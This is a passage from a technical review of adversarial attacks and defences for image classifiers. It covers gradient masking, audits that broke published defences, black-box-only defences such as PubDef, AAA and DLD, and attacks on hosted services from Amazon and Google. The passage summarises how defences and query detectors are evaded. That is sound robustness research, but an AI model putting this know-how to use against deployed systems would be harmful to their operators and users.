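Here z is Gaussian noise, and the total change stays within ε. At ε = 16/256, the least-likely-class version of this attack gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 26.6% for the plain one-step attack. Replacing the random step with another gradient step gave only 58.3%, so noise was a better first step than the gradient at the original image. Examples transferred from Inception-v4 gave 36.3%. This black-box attack therefore beat the plain one-step attack by about ten points, but the white-box attack that accounted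 for the curvature did far better than either.

The random step doesn't reliably detect this kind of masking. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on their wide FGSM-trained network, accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 95.0%.

Kurakin and colleagues overestimated their network's robustness to black-box attacks because they measured its robustness to one-step attacks with its own, damaged gradients. They had expected it to resist black-box attackers because the multi-step attacks that could fool it transferred poorly, and it seemed robust to the one-step attacks that transferred well. An early version of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem on MNIST, where an FGSM-trained network had an error rate of 3.6% under white-box FGSM and 18.2% under FGSM examples computed on a different architecture.

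One-step training can avoid this outcome. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues cite later work by Wong and colleagues, who trained with a single step from a random start and got white-box robustness close to that of PGD training. Wong and colleagues had to tune the step sizes and stop training early.

### A remedy for transfer attacks only

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by taking some of the training perturbations from other networks. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, alternates between attacking the current network and attacking fixed, previously trained networks. Changing the current network's weights doesn't affect the fixed networks' gradients, so training can't lower the loss on those examples by weakening the attack.

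The table gives error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256, so lower is better. The last column gives the highest error rate from 20 transfer attacks, using surrogates that were not used in training.

| Training of Inception-v3 | No attack | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Own examples and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
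| Own examples and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Adding fixed networks to the training ensemble lowered the error rate under transfer attacks and raised it under the white-box one-step attack. With three fixed networks, transfer attacks no longer caused more errors than the white-box one-step attack. But the network was no harder to fool for someone who had its weights, since the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly under multi-step attacks and the attack with a random first step as the network trained only on its own adversarial examples.

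Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error that a future transfer attack can cause, provided it is not much stronger than the attacks used in training, but later attacks were much stronger. Their most robust network, an Inception-ResNet, kept 73.0% accuracy under the strongest of their own transfer attacks. By 2020, an attack by Wu and colleagues that made better use of the surrogate's skip connections had reduced that accuracy to 22%. The 2020 note describes multi-step adversarial training as the state of the art against both white-box and black-box attackers, which matches Mądry and colleagues' prediction.

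### The audits of 2018

By 2018, many papers on new defences reported high accuracy under multi-step gradient attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attackers, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

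The paper lists results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

None of these could happen with an ideal white-box attack, so any of them shows that the attack in use is far from ideal. According to the paper, the list may not cover every case of masking.

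Uesato and colleagues ran a similar audit the same year, partly with SPSA, the query attack that estimates gradients from random directions. They tested four defences for which they expected the original tests to have missed adversarial examples, along with PGD training, for which they expected no such problem. The accuracies under the original tests come from their own replications.

| Defence | Original test | Accuracy | Uesato and colleagues' attack | Accuracy |
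|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | Transferred PGD | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet | Transfer from the undefended network | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Transfer from an ensemble of 21 fixed versions | 36% | Gradients averaged over the random choices | 1% |
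| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | White-box PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The radius was 2 intensity levels for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10.

A query attack succeeded where gradients had failed in only two of these cases, JPEG compression and PixelDefend. JPEG compression rounds values, so ordinary PGD has no usable gradient. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which estimates how likely an image is, to make small changes that raise each input's estimated likelihood before classification. The gradient vanishes when computed back through all those changes. SPSA, the query attack, needs only the final scores, so it avoids both problems.

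Attacking PixelDefend with SPSA took a lot of compute because each query runs the whole purification, so Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images. The 10% accuracy they measured is therefore uncertain by about six points either way, which is small compared with the 65-point drop. *Obfuscated Gradients* reported 9% accuracy for the same defence under a white-box attack that worked around the broken gradient. So SPSA beat standard gradient attacks here, but a white-box attack designed for the defence did equally well.

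The denoiser and the random resizing defence failed for a different reason. The denoiser is a neural network that cleans a picture before the classifier sees it, and it has good gradients. Its designers ran their "white-box" attack on the classifier alone and then fed the results through the denoiser, which made it a transfer attack. When Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, ordinary PGD fooled it on every picture. PGD therefore beat black-box attacks here, as the original argument predicts.

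Another defence in the audit only detects attacks, using a generative model to flag unlikely images. It flagged 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples and wrongly flagged 1% of normal images. Uesato and colleagues then ran PGD on a loss that rewarded both a wrong label and a high likelihood under the generative model. With the same threshold, the detector caught none of the resulting examples.

PGD training is the only defence in the table against which the new attack did worse than the original test. SPSA used up to 100 steps and 8,192 slope estimates per step, so a lack of queries is unlikely to explain its failure. *Obfuscated Gradients* also measured 47% accuracy and found no sign of masking in PGD training. It reached this judgement because its optimisation attacks succeeded on some pictures without contradicting the claimed accuracy, and because Mądry and colleagues had themselves run tests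 for all the warning signs. That is good evidence about the ℓ∞ ball used in training, but *Obfuscated Gradients* also notes that such training gives only limited robustness under other distance measures.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an older defence that masks gradients through the scale of the scores. A network turns its raw scores s into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a temperature T:

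$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a "teacher" network at a high temperature T, trains a second network of the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at that temperature, and then deploys the second network at T = 1. To give sensible probabilities at T = 100, the network must learn raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose the correct class's score is 500 higher than the next highest. At T = 100, the runner-up has a relative weight of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. At T = 1, its weight is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero.

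After distillation, gradient attacks that had almost always succeeded worked on only 0.5% of pictures. Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks with their Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. The label depends on which score is largest, so multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

On MNIST, the median change needed to fool the distilled network was only about 8% larger in ℓ2 norm than for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 it was about 50% larger but still tiny, with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.2 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. FGSM failed completely on both distilled networks.

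Brendel and colleagues did not run PGD in this comparison. They point out that gradient attacks recover almost all of their success when the attacker computes the gradient from the raw scores instead of the probabilities. The defence therefore stops only white-box attackers who don't look at how it works.

### The MNIST network and the 2-norm

The most serious problem for the original claim involves an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They also attacked it with PGD under an ℓ2 limit and reported that it kept quite good accuracy even when the perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 4.5. They noted that perturbations of about that length were large enough to confuse people.

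Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, reached the opposite conclusion. They attacked the network with many methods, including the Boundary Attack, transfer attacks and attacks with numerically estimated gradients, and kept the smallest successful change for each picture. These changes were as small as the ones that fool undefended networks, both under the ℓ2 norm and by the number of pixels changed. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on an undefended MNIST network, the Boundary Attack's median change had an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Schott and colleagues describe the network they attacked as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm.

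The network's thresholding filters are a likely explanation. Suppose every filter in the first layer ignores pixel values below 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.3, which is below the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 1.5 can concentrate the change on a few pixels and raise eight black ones to 0.53. The network was not trained on such changes, so there is no reason to expect it to classify the altered image correctly.

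PGD has trouble finding that change because the filters' gradient is zero for every black pixel. Random starts don't help much, because a random perturbation of length 1.5 spreads over 784 pixels and moves each one by about 0.05, far below the threshold. In the ℓ∞ ball, a random start moves many pixels by 0.2 or more.

The Boundary Attack avoids this problem because it starts from heavy random noise, in which about half of the pixels are already above 0.5. It therefore doesn't depend on the gradient at black pixels, which is zero, to determine whether raising them would help.

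*Obfuscated Gradients* gives a reason why the PGD result was suspect. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed, so high accuracy under changes that confuse people suggests that the attack is failing, not that the network is robust.

This case does not refute the claim for the ℓ∞ ball. A change is guaranteed to lie inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 only if its ℓ2 length is at most 0.3, and most of the interesting ℓ2 attacks are longer. Within the ℓ∞ ball, researchers with access to the weights have lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, and Schott and colleagues cite 88.79% accuracy as the best result against it.

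PGD and the Boundary Attack both searched for small ℓ2 changes to the same network's inputs, and the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, found much smaller ones. This refutes the extension to another norm. A PGD-trained network can still mask its gradients outside the region that training covered. The broader conjecture that PGD is close to the best first-order attack therefore needs the condition that evaluators either test on the perturbation set used in training or check PGD against other attacks.

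Training on more norms doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against gradient attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms together (ℓ1 limits the sum of all the changes). The networks reached only about 50% robust accuracy, which Tramèr and Boneh attribute to gradient masking. If PGD can't find the harmful ℓ2 changes during training, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

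MNIST is also unusual because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, over 80% of the pixel values in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 before classification, an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 can flip at most those 6%, or about 47 pixels. An ordinary network with rounded inputs had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack, close to the PGD-trained network's result.

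Mądry and colleagues had failed to get robustness by building thresholds into a network by hand, perhaps because their filters still passed on every variation above the threshold, while rounding removes it. In either case, the robustness depends on the digits being nearly black and white. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and the PGD-trained one, although both classified more than 95% of the rotated digits correctly without the attack. Few other datasets have this structure, so neither the network's ℓ∞ robustness nor its form of masking is a good guide to what happens with photographs.

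### Masking that stops query attacks too

JPEG compression and PixelDefend had visible features, such as rounding or a long chain of calculations, that should make an evaluator distrust the gradient. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks via Fully Convolutional and Differentiable Front End with a Skip Connection*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced gradient masking without such features. They placed a small convolutional network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it for about one epoch with a low learning rate. Every operation was differentiable, and accuracy on unattacked pictures stayed about the same. The combined network was nevertheless unusually resistant to the gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

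Query attacks still worked to some extent against a single network, so a black-box attack beating PGD could have exposed the gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues then combined several such networks into an ensemble that answers each query with a randomly chosen member, and the query attacks mostly failed too. This is probably because Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing two scores. If the scores come from different networks, the comparison is a poor measure of the change's effect.

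With an adversarially trained classifier behind the front end, the randomized ensemble had an estimated 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the defence reduced this to 18.2%. Without adversarial training, ensembles that scored near the state of the art under AutoAttack had almost no accuracy under adapted attacks. Neither AutoAttack's white-box attacks nor its query component revealed these weaknesses.

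### How to read a reversal

If a black-box attack beats PGD on the same images and perturbation set, the PGD result overestimates the classifier's robust accuracy. The cause is harder to establish, because masked gradients and a badly configured white-box attack produce the same result.

A black-box attack can also beat a white-box one on an undefended network, where nobody has tried to hide the gradients. White-box FGSM reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary wide CIFAR-10 network to 32.7%, while FGSM from an independently trained copy reduced it to 21.3%. White-box PGD was stronger than both and reduced it to 3.5%. Tramèr and colleagues found that a random first step strengthened the one-step attack on all their ImageNet networks, including ordinary ones, which suggests that some curvature in the loss near the data is normal.

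A black-box attack can also win because the evaluator chose a weak white-box attack, which can make a defence look faulty when it isn't. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was 14% smaller in ℓ2 distance than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient method. On ResNet-50 it was about a third smaller. They had left the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings, and on ResNet-50 another gradient attack, DeepFool, found smaller perturbations than either. Before blaming the defence, an evaluator should therefore rerun the white-box attack with more steps, more restarts and a different loss, and check whether the black-box attack still wins.

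The absence of a reversal is weaker evidence still, because it depends on which black-box attack the evaluator tried. Someone who tested the wide FGSM-trained network only with FGSM, using an FGSM-trained surrogate for the transfer test, would have measured 95.1% accuracy in the white-box test and 92.2% in the transfer test. These figures are close, but PGD shows that the true robust accuracy is zero.

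An average over many black-box attacks can also mislead. The guided denoiser won a 2017 competition with an average accuracy of 95.3% against more than 100 attacks, submitted by people who didn't know which defence they were attacking. Tramèr and colleagues report that some of those attacks reduced its accuracy to as low as 11.8%. The competition had therefore exposed the weakness that Uesato and colleagues later confirmed with PGD, although it wasn't visible in the winning average.

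## Tests of defences built only against black-box attackers

PGD training lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, even if nobody ever attacks it. If attackers don't have the weights, a narrower defence might be enough. Several groups have built defences meant only for black-box attackers, and some of these outperform adversarially trained networks against the attackers they were designed for.

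### Training against public networks

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, consider an attacker who can download any public network for the same task and run a transfer attack from it. This attacker can't train a network or make the many queries that a query attack needs. The researchers expect the operator to deal with query attacks separately, for instance by limiting the query rate or hiding the classifier's scores.

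Like ensemble adversarial training, PubDef takes its perturbations from fixed networks:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\,L(\theta,x_i,y)\Big]$$

Here xᵢ is the picture after a PGD attack on the i-th public network, and πᵢ is the weight given to that network. The attacked pictures don't depend on θ, so the program can make them all before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training for 50 passes through the data takes about as long as 26 passes of ordinary adversarial training.

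For CIFAR-10, they used four public networks: one with ordinary training, one adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, one adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, and one trained to cope with corrupted images. For ImageNet, they used three, because adversarially trained ℓ2 networks were hard to find. They then tested each defence against 264 attacks, made by running 11 attack methods on each of 24 public networks. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging attack.

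| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst transfer attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef does better than adversarial training in every column, but the ImageNet comparison may be unfair. The adversarially trained network in that test is a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and the 24 surrogates include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also by them. If they are the same network, the attacker had the target's own weights, and accuracy should be close to the white-box figure. It is 36.2%, and RobustBench lists 34.96% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the white-box setting. The CIFAR-10 baseline isn't among the surrogates, so the 20-point gap there is better evidence for PubDef.

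### Guessing the attacker's surrogates

The CIFAR-10 network was trained on PGD attacks generated against only four networks. Its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst of those four attacks and 88.6% under the worst of the full set of 264 attacks, so its robustness carried over well to unfamiliar surrogates and attack methods. On ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 70.6% and 63.0%.

This worked only when the training set covered every kind of surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network four times, leaving out a different one of its four surrogate networks each time. Accuracy under the worst attack fell to 83.4% without the ordinary network and 80.6% without the ℓ∞ one. It fell to 60.1% without the ℓ2 network and 56.9% without the corruption-trained one, which is worse than adversarial training. In each case, the most damaging attack came from the kind of network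 they left out.

Choosing the four networks at random, regardless of group, gave an average of 62.9%, while choosing one at random from each group gave 77.3%. The defender therefore has to know what kinds of surrogate exist, and probably needs some luck or testing to pick good examples. For ImageNet, the selection procedure checked transfer attacks from every public network and replaced one source as a result, so the final test was not entirely independent of the training.

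An attacker could also train a private surrogate, perhaps using labels from the target. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that this might bypass the defence, but exclude it from their threat model. The exclusion matters because an independently trained copy of the target was the most damaging surrogate in the 2017 experiments on PGD-trained networks.

Query attacks are a more immediate problem for PubDef. After 1,000 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. PubDef can therefore replace adversarial training only if something else stops query attacks.

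### Changing the learning rate

Even the settings of ordinary training affect black-box attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained networks with different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. They then attacked the networks at 8/255, both by transfer from ten surrogates and with 500 queries of Square Attack. The table gives some of their results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

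| Learning rate | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Lower learning rates made models more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. The largest gains, of 64 and 28 percentage points, came from ensembles of three networks, each trained on a different third of the data. The 28-point gain partly reflects a better classifier, since accuracy without attack also rose from 75% to 92%. On ImageNet, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered accuracy under transfer attacks from 20% to 11% and raised accuracy under query attacks from 12% to 34%.

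Zimmer and Karame explain the opposite trends through smoothness. Training with a high learning rate tends to end in a flat region of weight space, which also makes the loss smoother with respect to the input image, so a query attacker needs a larger perturbation. A low learning rate gives a more sharply curved loss, whose gradients are less like those of a typical surrogate. In their measurements, the median cosine similarity between the target's and surrogate's gradients fell from about 0.25 towards zero as the target's learning rate decreased.

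All ten surrogates used the default training settings, so an attacker who trained surrogates with a low learning rate might recover some of the lost alignment.

Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size for one setting that resists both transfer and query attacks. The best single network had 87% accuracy without attack, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Their adversarially trained comparison had 86%, 69% and 68%, but it could take up to 40 hours of GPU time to train. Tuning takes little compute and improves robustness for someone who can't run adversarial training, but it doesn't replace it.

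### Adding noise to every query

Random noise makes a query attacker's comparisons between pictures less reliable. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) found that adding a little noise to each input could neutralise most of the eight query attacks tested, with almost no loss of accuracy. Other defences also add noise to the network's internal features, but *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that these reduce accuracy much more and take much longer to train.

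Qin and colleagues studied what determines whether input noise works. Suppose the attacker compares the loss at x with the loss a short distance μ away in a random Gaussian direction u. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to each picture, so the attacker sees

$$L(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-L(x+\nu v_2)$$

If the loss is linear nearby with gradient g, the useful part of this difference is μ(u·g), which is typically about μ‖g‖₂. The noise contributes ν(v₁ − v₂)·g, typically about 1.4ν‖g‖₂. By the same reasoning as for NES, an attacker who averages over many directions needs about

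$$1+2\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right)^2$$

times as many of them to get an equally accurate gradient. That is 3 times as many when the two sizes are equal, and 51 times as many when the defender's noise is five times larger.

An attacker who knows that a defence adds noise can take larger steps when estimating the gradient. When Qin and colleagues set both the noise size and the step size μ to 0.01, NES almost never failed. But larger steps also make the estimate less accurate, and raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

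The attacker can also submit each picture many times and average the outputs. A hundred repeats reduce the noise to a tenth of its size but take a hundred times as many queries. Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect, and prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with the square of ν/μ. An upper bound doesn't rule out a much faster attack, and Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender needs a lower bound.

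Noise can change the predicted label as well as the scores. An attacker who sees only labels works close to the decision boundary, where the same picture may get a different label each time. The noise also causes errors for ordinary users, some of whose pictures lie near a boundary. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, noise of size 0.02 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 96.3% to 89.2%.

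The same noise largely fixed PubDef's weakness to Square Attack, raising accuracy after 1,000 queries from 8.8% to 79.8%. But it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of PubDef's advantage over adversarial training on that measure.

### Altering the scores

A defender can run the network normally and change the scores before returning them, instead of disturbing the input. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), does this to make an attacker's progress look like failure. It divides the possible values of the margin into intervals, 6 units long by default, and reverses the order of the values within each interval.

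Suppose the true margin is 5 and the linear version of AAA shows the attacker a margin of 1. A better adversarial picture lowers the true margin to 4, but the attacker sees the margin rise to 2 and discards the picture. AAA never changes the sign of the margin, so the label stays the same. It also adjusts the scores so that the reported confidence better matches how often the network is right.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network with AAA had 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack. An adversarially trained network had 67.44%, and an ordinary network with input noise had 49.15%. Accuracy on unattacked images was about 94.8% with AAA and 87.0% with adversarial training.

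An attacker who suspects the reversal can easily exploit it. When Chen and colleagues made the search accept pictures that seemed worse, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They proposed a second version in which the reported margin follows a wave, so that it is misleading in only some places. With this version, accuracy under the same reversed search was 76.41%.

Fu and colleagues found that the wave does not stop their search, which looks for lower margins until it gets stuck, then for higher ones, and keeps alternating. Their replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), splits each interval into many narrow bands. In half of the bands the reported margin is high and falls with the true one, while in the other half it is low and rises as the true one falls. With their settings, true margins of 5, 4.9 and 4 become 0.3, 5.2 and 0.6. The attacker can't tell which kind of band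 a picture is in, so neither direction of search is reliable.

They tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended network classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the standard and alternating searches, they tried two that sometimes accept a picture that looks worse. These are the results for a WideResNet-50:

| Defence | No attack | Standard search | Worst of four searches |
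|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, size 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

DLD resisted the attacks best, but its designers chose those attacks. AAA had survived its own designers' adaptive tests before Fu and colleagues broke it, so DLD needs tests by other groups. According to a theorem in the paper, the standard search is very unlikely to succeed against a randomised form of DLD, however many queries it makes. This holds if the true margin starts at 6 or more and each step changes it only a little. But the standard search made the defended network misclassify 27.7% of pictures, so these conditions probably often do not hold in practice.

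The altered scores can also mislead users. If only two classes are plausible, a true margin of 5 corresponds to 99% confidence, but DLD returns a margin of 0.3, which corresponds to 57%. A smaller interval distorts the scores less but gives weaker protection.

AAA and DLD leave every label unchanged, so they do nothing against an attacker who ignores the scores, and they can never protect a classifier better than returning labels alone would. Chen and colleagues consider label-only attacks too slow to be a serious threat. That seems reasonable for ImageNet, where Sitawarin and colleagues found that HopSkipJump needed changes averaging 0.20 per pixel on an undefended network after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.028 for an undefended network, which is within the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), and 0.154 for an adversarially trained one.

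### Detecting related queries

An operator can also look for attacks in the queries, since ordinary users rarely submit thousands of versions of the same picture. Blacklight, a detector from 2020, stores a compact fingerprint of each picture and flags new pictures whose fingerprints overlap heavily with earlier ones. The operator can then reject the query or block the account.

This approach doesn't change the network or its accuracy on accepted pictures, and it works whether the service returns scores or labels. It can't detect a transfer attack that arrives as a single picture. Qin and colleagues also point out that storing and searching a long history takes a lot of memory and computation.

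Blacklight and similar detectors did well against standard query attacks, but researchers later evaded them with attacks adapted to the detectors. Detection still makes attacks harder, and Fu and colleagues note that it forces attackers to use fewer queries. But it adds little protection to a network like PubDef, which an attacker can break with 1,000 undetected queries.

### Relying on secret weights

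Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its key. A model's weights make a poor key because they are stored on every server or device that runs the model, and replacing them means training a new network. If the operator trained both networks in the same way, the leaked one would be an excellent surrogate for its replacement. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that PubDef is unsuitable for models that ship to users, who can extract the weights.

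A leak would affect these defences in different ways:

- PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% under white-box PGD.
- AAA and DLD offer no protection, because the attacker can run the network without the module that changes the scores.
- Input noise slows the attacker down only slightly, since averaging gradients over the noise needs no queries to the service.
- Query detection sees nothing, because the attacker can search on a private copy.
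- Tuned hyperparameters leave little protection. The best single network had 30% accuracy after 500 queries, and a white-box attacker can do at least as much damage.

Adversarial training loses least, since its usual robustness figures already assume that the attacker has the weights.

The argument for matching the defence to the attacker's real access is that it sacrifices less accuracy on unattacked pictures. On ImageNet, PubDef classified 78.6% of these correctly and the adversarially trained network 63.0%. If the adversarially trained network keeps 35% accuracy under a white-box attack and PubDef keeps none, adversarial training gives better average accuracy only when white-box attackers produce more than about 31% of all pictures and the rest are unattacked, and few services could face a share close to that.

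Average accuracy is the right measure for a photo-sorting service, where one more mistake hardly matters. But a single successful attack may defeat the whole purpose of a face-recognition lock, so its operator shouldn't judge it by average accuracy and has good reason to accept much lower ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness that holds even if the model leaks.

The two approaches can also be combined. When Chen and colleagues added AAA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack rose from 67.44% to 80.13%, with no loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures. An attacker who ignored the scores or stole the weights would still have to fool the adversarially trained network.

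## Black-box attacks on deployed classifiers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked a network on their own hardware. The network received exactly the pixel values they sent, used labels they knew, and never blocked them. Attacks on hosted services are better evidence that the threat is real, but weaker evidence about PGD training, because operators rarely disclose how they trained their models.

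### The first attacks on hosted models

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that automated services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained and hosted. They saw only the predicted labels, which they used to train surrogate models. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made using its surrogate. The researchers attacked only classifiers in their own accounts, so they harmed nobody, and they informed all three companies.

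*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the Amazon test in more detail. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training set, kept the service's default settings, and got a classifier with 92.17% accuracy. They started with 100 digits and made 800 queries to train a logistic regression surrogate. They then used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to alter each of the 10,000 test digits, and Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of them. Google's classifier mislabelled 88.94% after 800 queries. With a neural network as the surrogate, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 87.44% after 800 queries and 96.78% after 6,400.

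These rates include digits that the classifier mislabelled even without the attack, but this makes little difference for Amazon. Even if all 783 digits that Amazon's classifier had mislabelled stayed wrong, the attack made it mislabel at least 95.9% of the digits it had labelled correctly.

Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression model, which probably explains why the attack needed so few queries. It was an easy target, too. At the same radius, transferred FGSM examples left Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network with 95.4% accuracy. The two attacks used different surrogates, so the results are only roughly comparable, but the gap shows that an attack on an undefended service reveals little about a defended one.

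Later targets were closer to real products. In 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a hosted image-recognition service, by transfer from other networks. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service. Google had trained that classifier on large amounts of its own data, so the attackers didn't know the training data, the training process or the architecture. The service in the earlier 2016 tests had trained a classifier on whatever the customer uploaded.

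Tests on commercial services have often been very small because queries cost money. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that researchers had tried the Boundary Attack and a later label-only attack, QEBA, on only three to five images each. Tests this small show that an attack can work, but give almost no information about how often it succeeds.

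### What changes outside the laboratory

A service may resize or compress a picture before classifying it, which can erase an adversarial perturbation. It may also accept only 8-bit images, in which the smallest change to a pixel value is 1/255. Many label-only attacks measure the distance to the decision boundary much more finely than that, so they need adapting to work on a real service.

The labels may be unfamiliar too. If a service labels a picture "pet" where ImageNet has a breed of dog, the attacker has to decide whether "animal" would count as a wrong answer, so the attack's success rate depends partly on that judgement.

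Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) studied some of these obstacles in *How stealthy is stealthy*. Their target was their own ResNet152V2, not a hosted service, although the paper's subtitle refers to the real world. They ran score-based attacks that tried to make the network label cats as dogs, with 150 samples per attack, and then compressed the results as JPEGs. Only 15.33% of the Square Attack examples and 2.00% of the SimBA examples "survived", which mostly meant that the network's confidence in the label "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

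ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, blurs its gradient estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together. The conclusion reports "adversarial success" in 89% of cases after compression, but that figure is the share of examples whose confidence fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an example could lose 0.25 and no longer fool the network. After compression, 18.67% of the examples still fooled it.

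Square Attack was the strongest query attack in the tests on PGD-trained networks, but it was also the easiest to notice. A simple detector based on spatial frequencies distinguished its examples from normal pictures with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was 0.50 on ECLIPSE examples. In a survey of 127 people, 8.94% of ratings for Square Attack pictures were "not altered" or "slightly visible", compared with 62.55% for ECLIPSE and 82.34% for a version of SimBA that changes spatial frequencies instead of pixels. The survey used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, so the perturbations would be harder to see at the smaller limit of 8/255.

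### Counting the queries that get flagged

An attacker who wants to find the decision boundary of a filter for malware or sexual images has to submit a lot of the content it is meant to catch. Each time the filter flags a query, the operator may restrict or close the account. The operator of a service that sorts holiday photographs has no reason to object to any particular query.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replace the usual query count with a cost:

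$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here c₀ is the cost of making any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost when the filter flags it. To estimate the ratio between them, they looked at the published rules of two social networks. Facebook let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that c_flagged is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀. This is an educated guess, since neither company publishes how its filters work.

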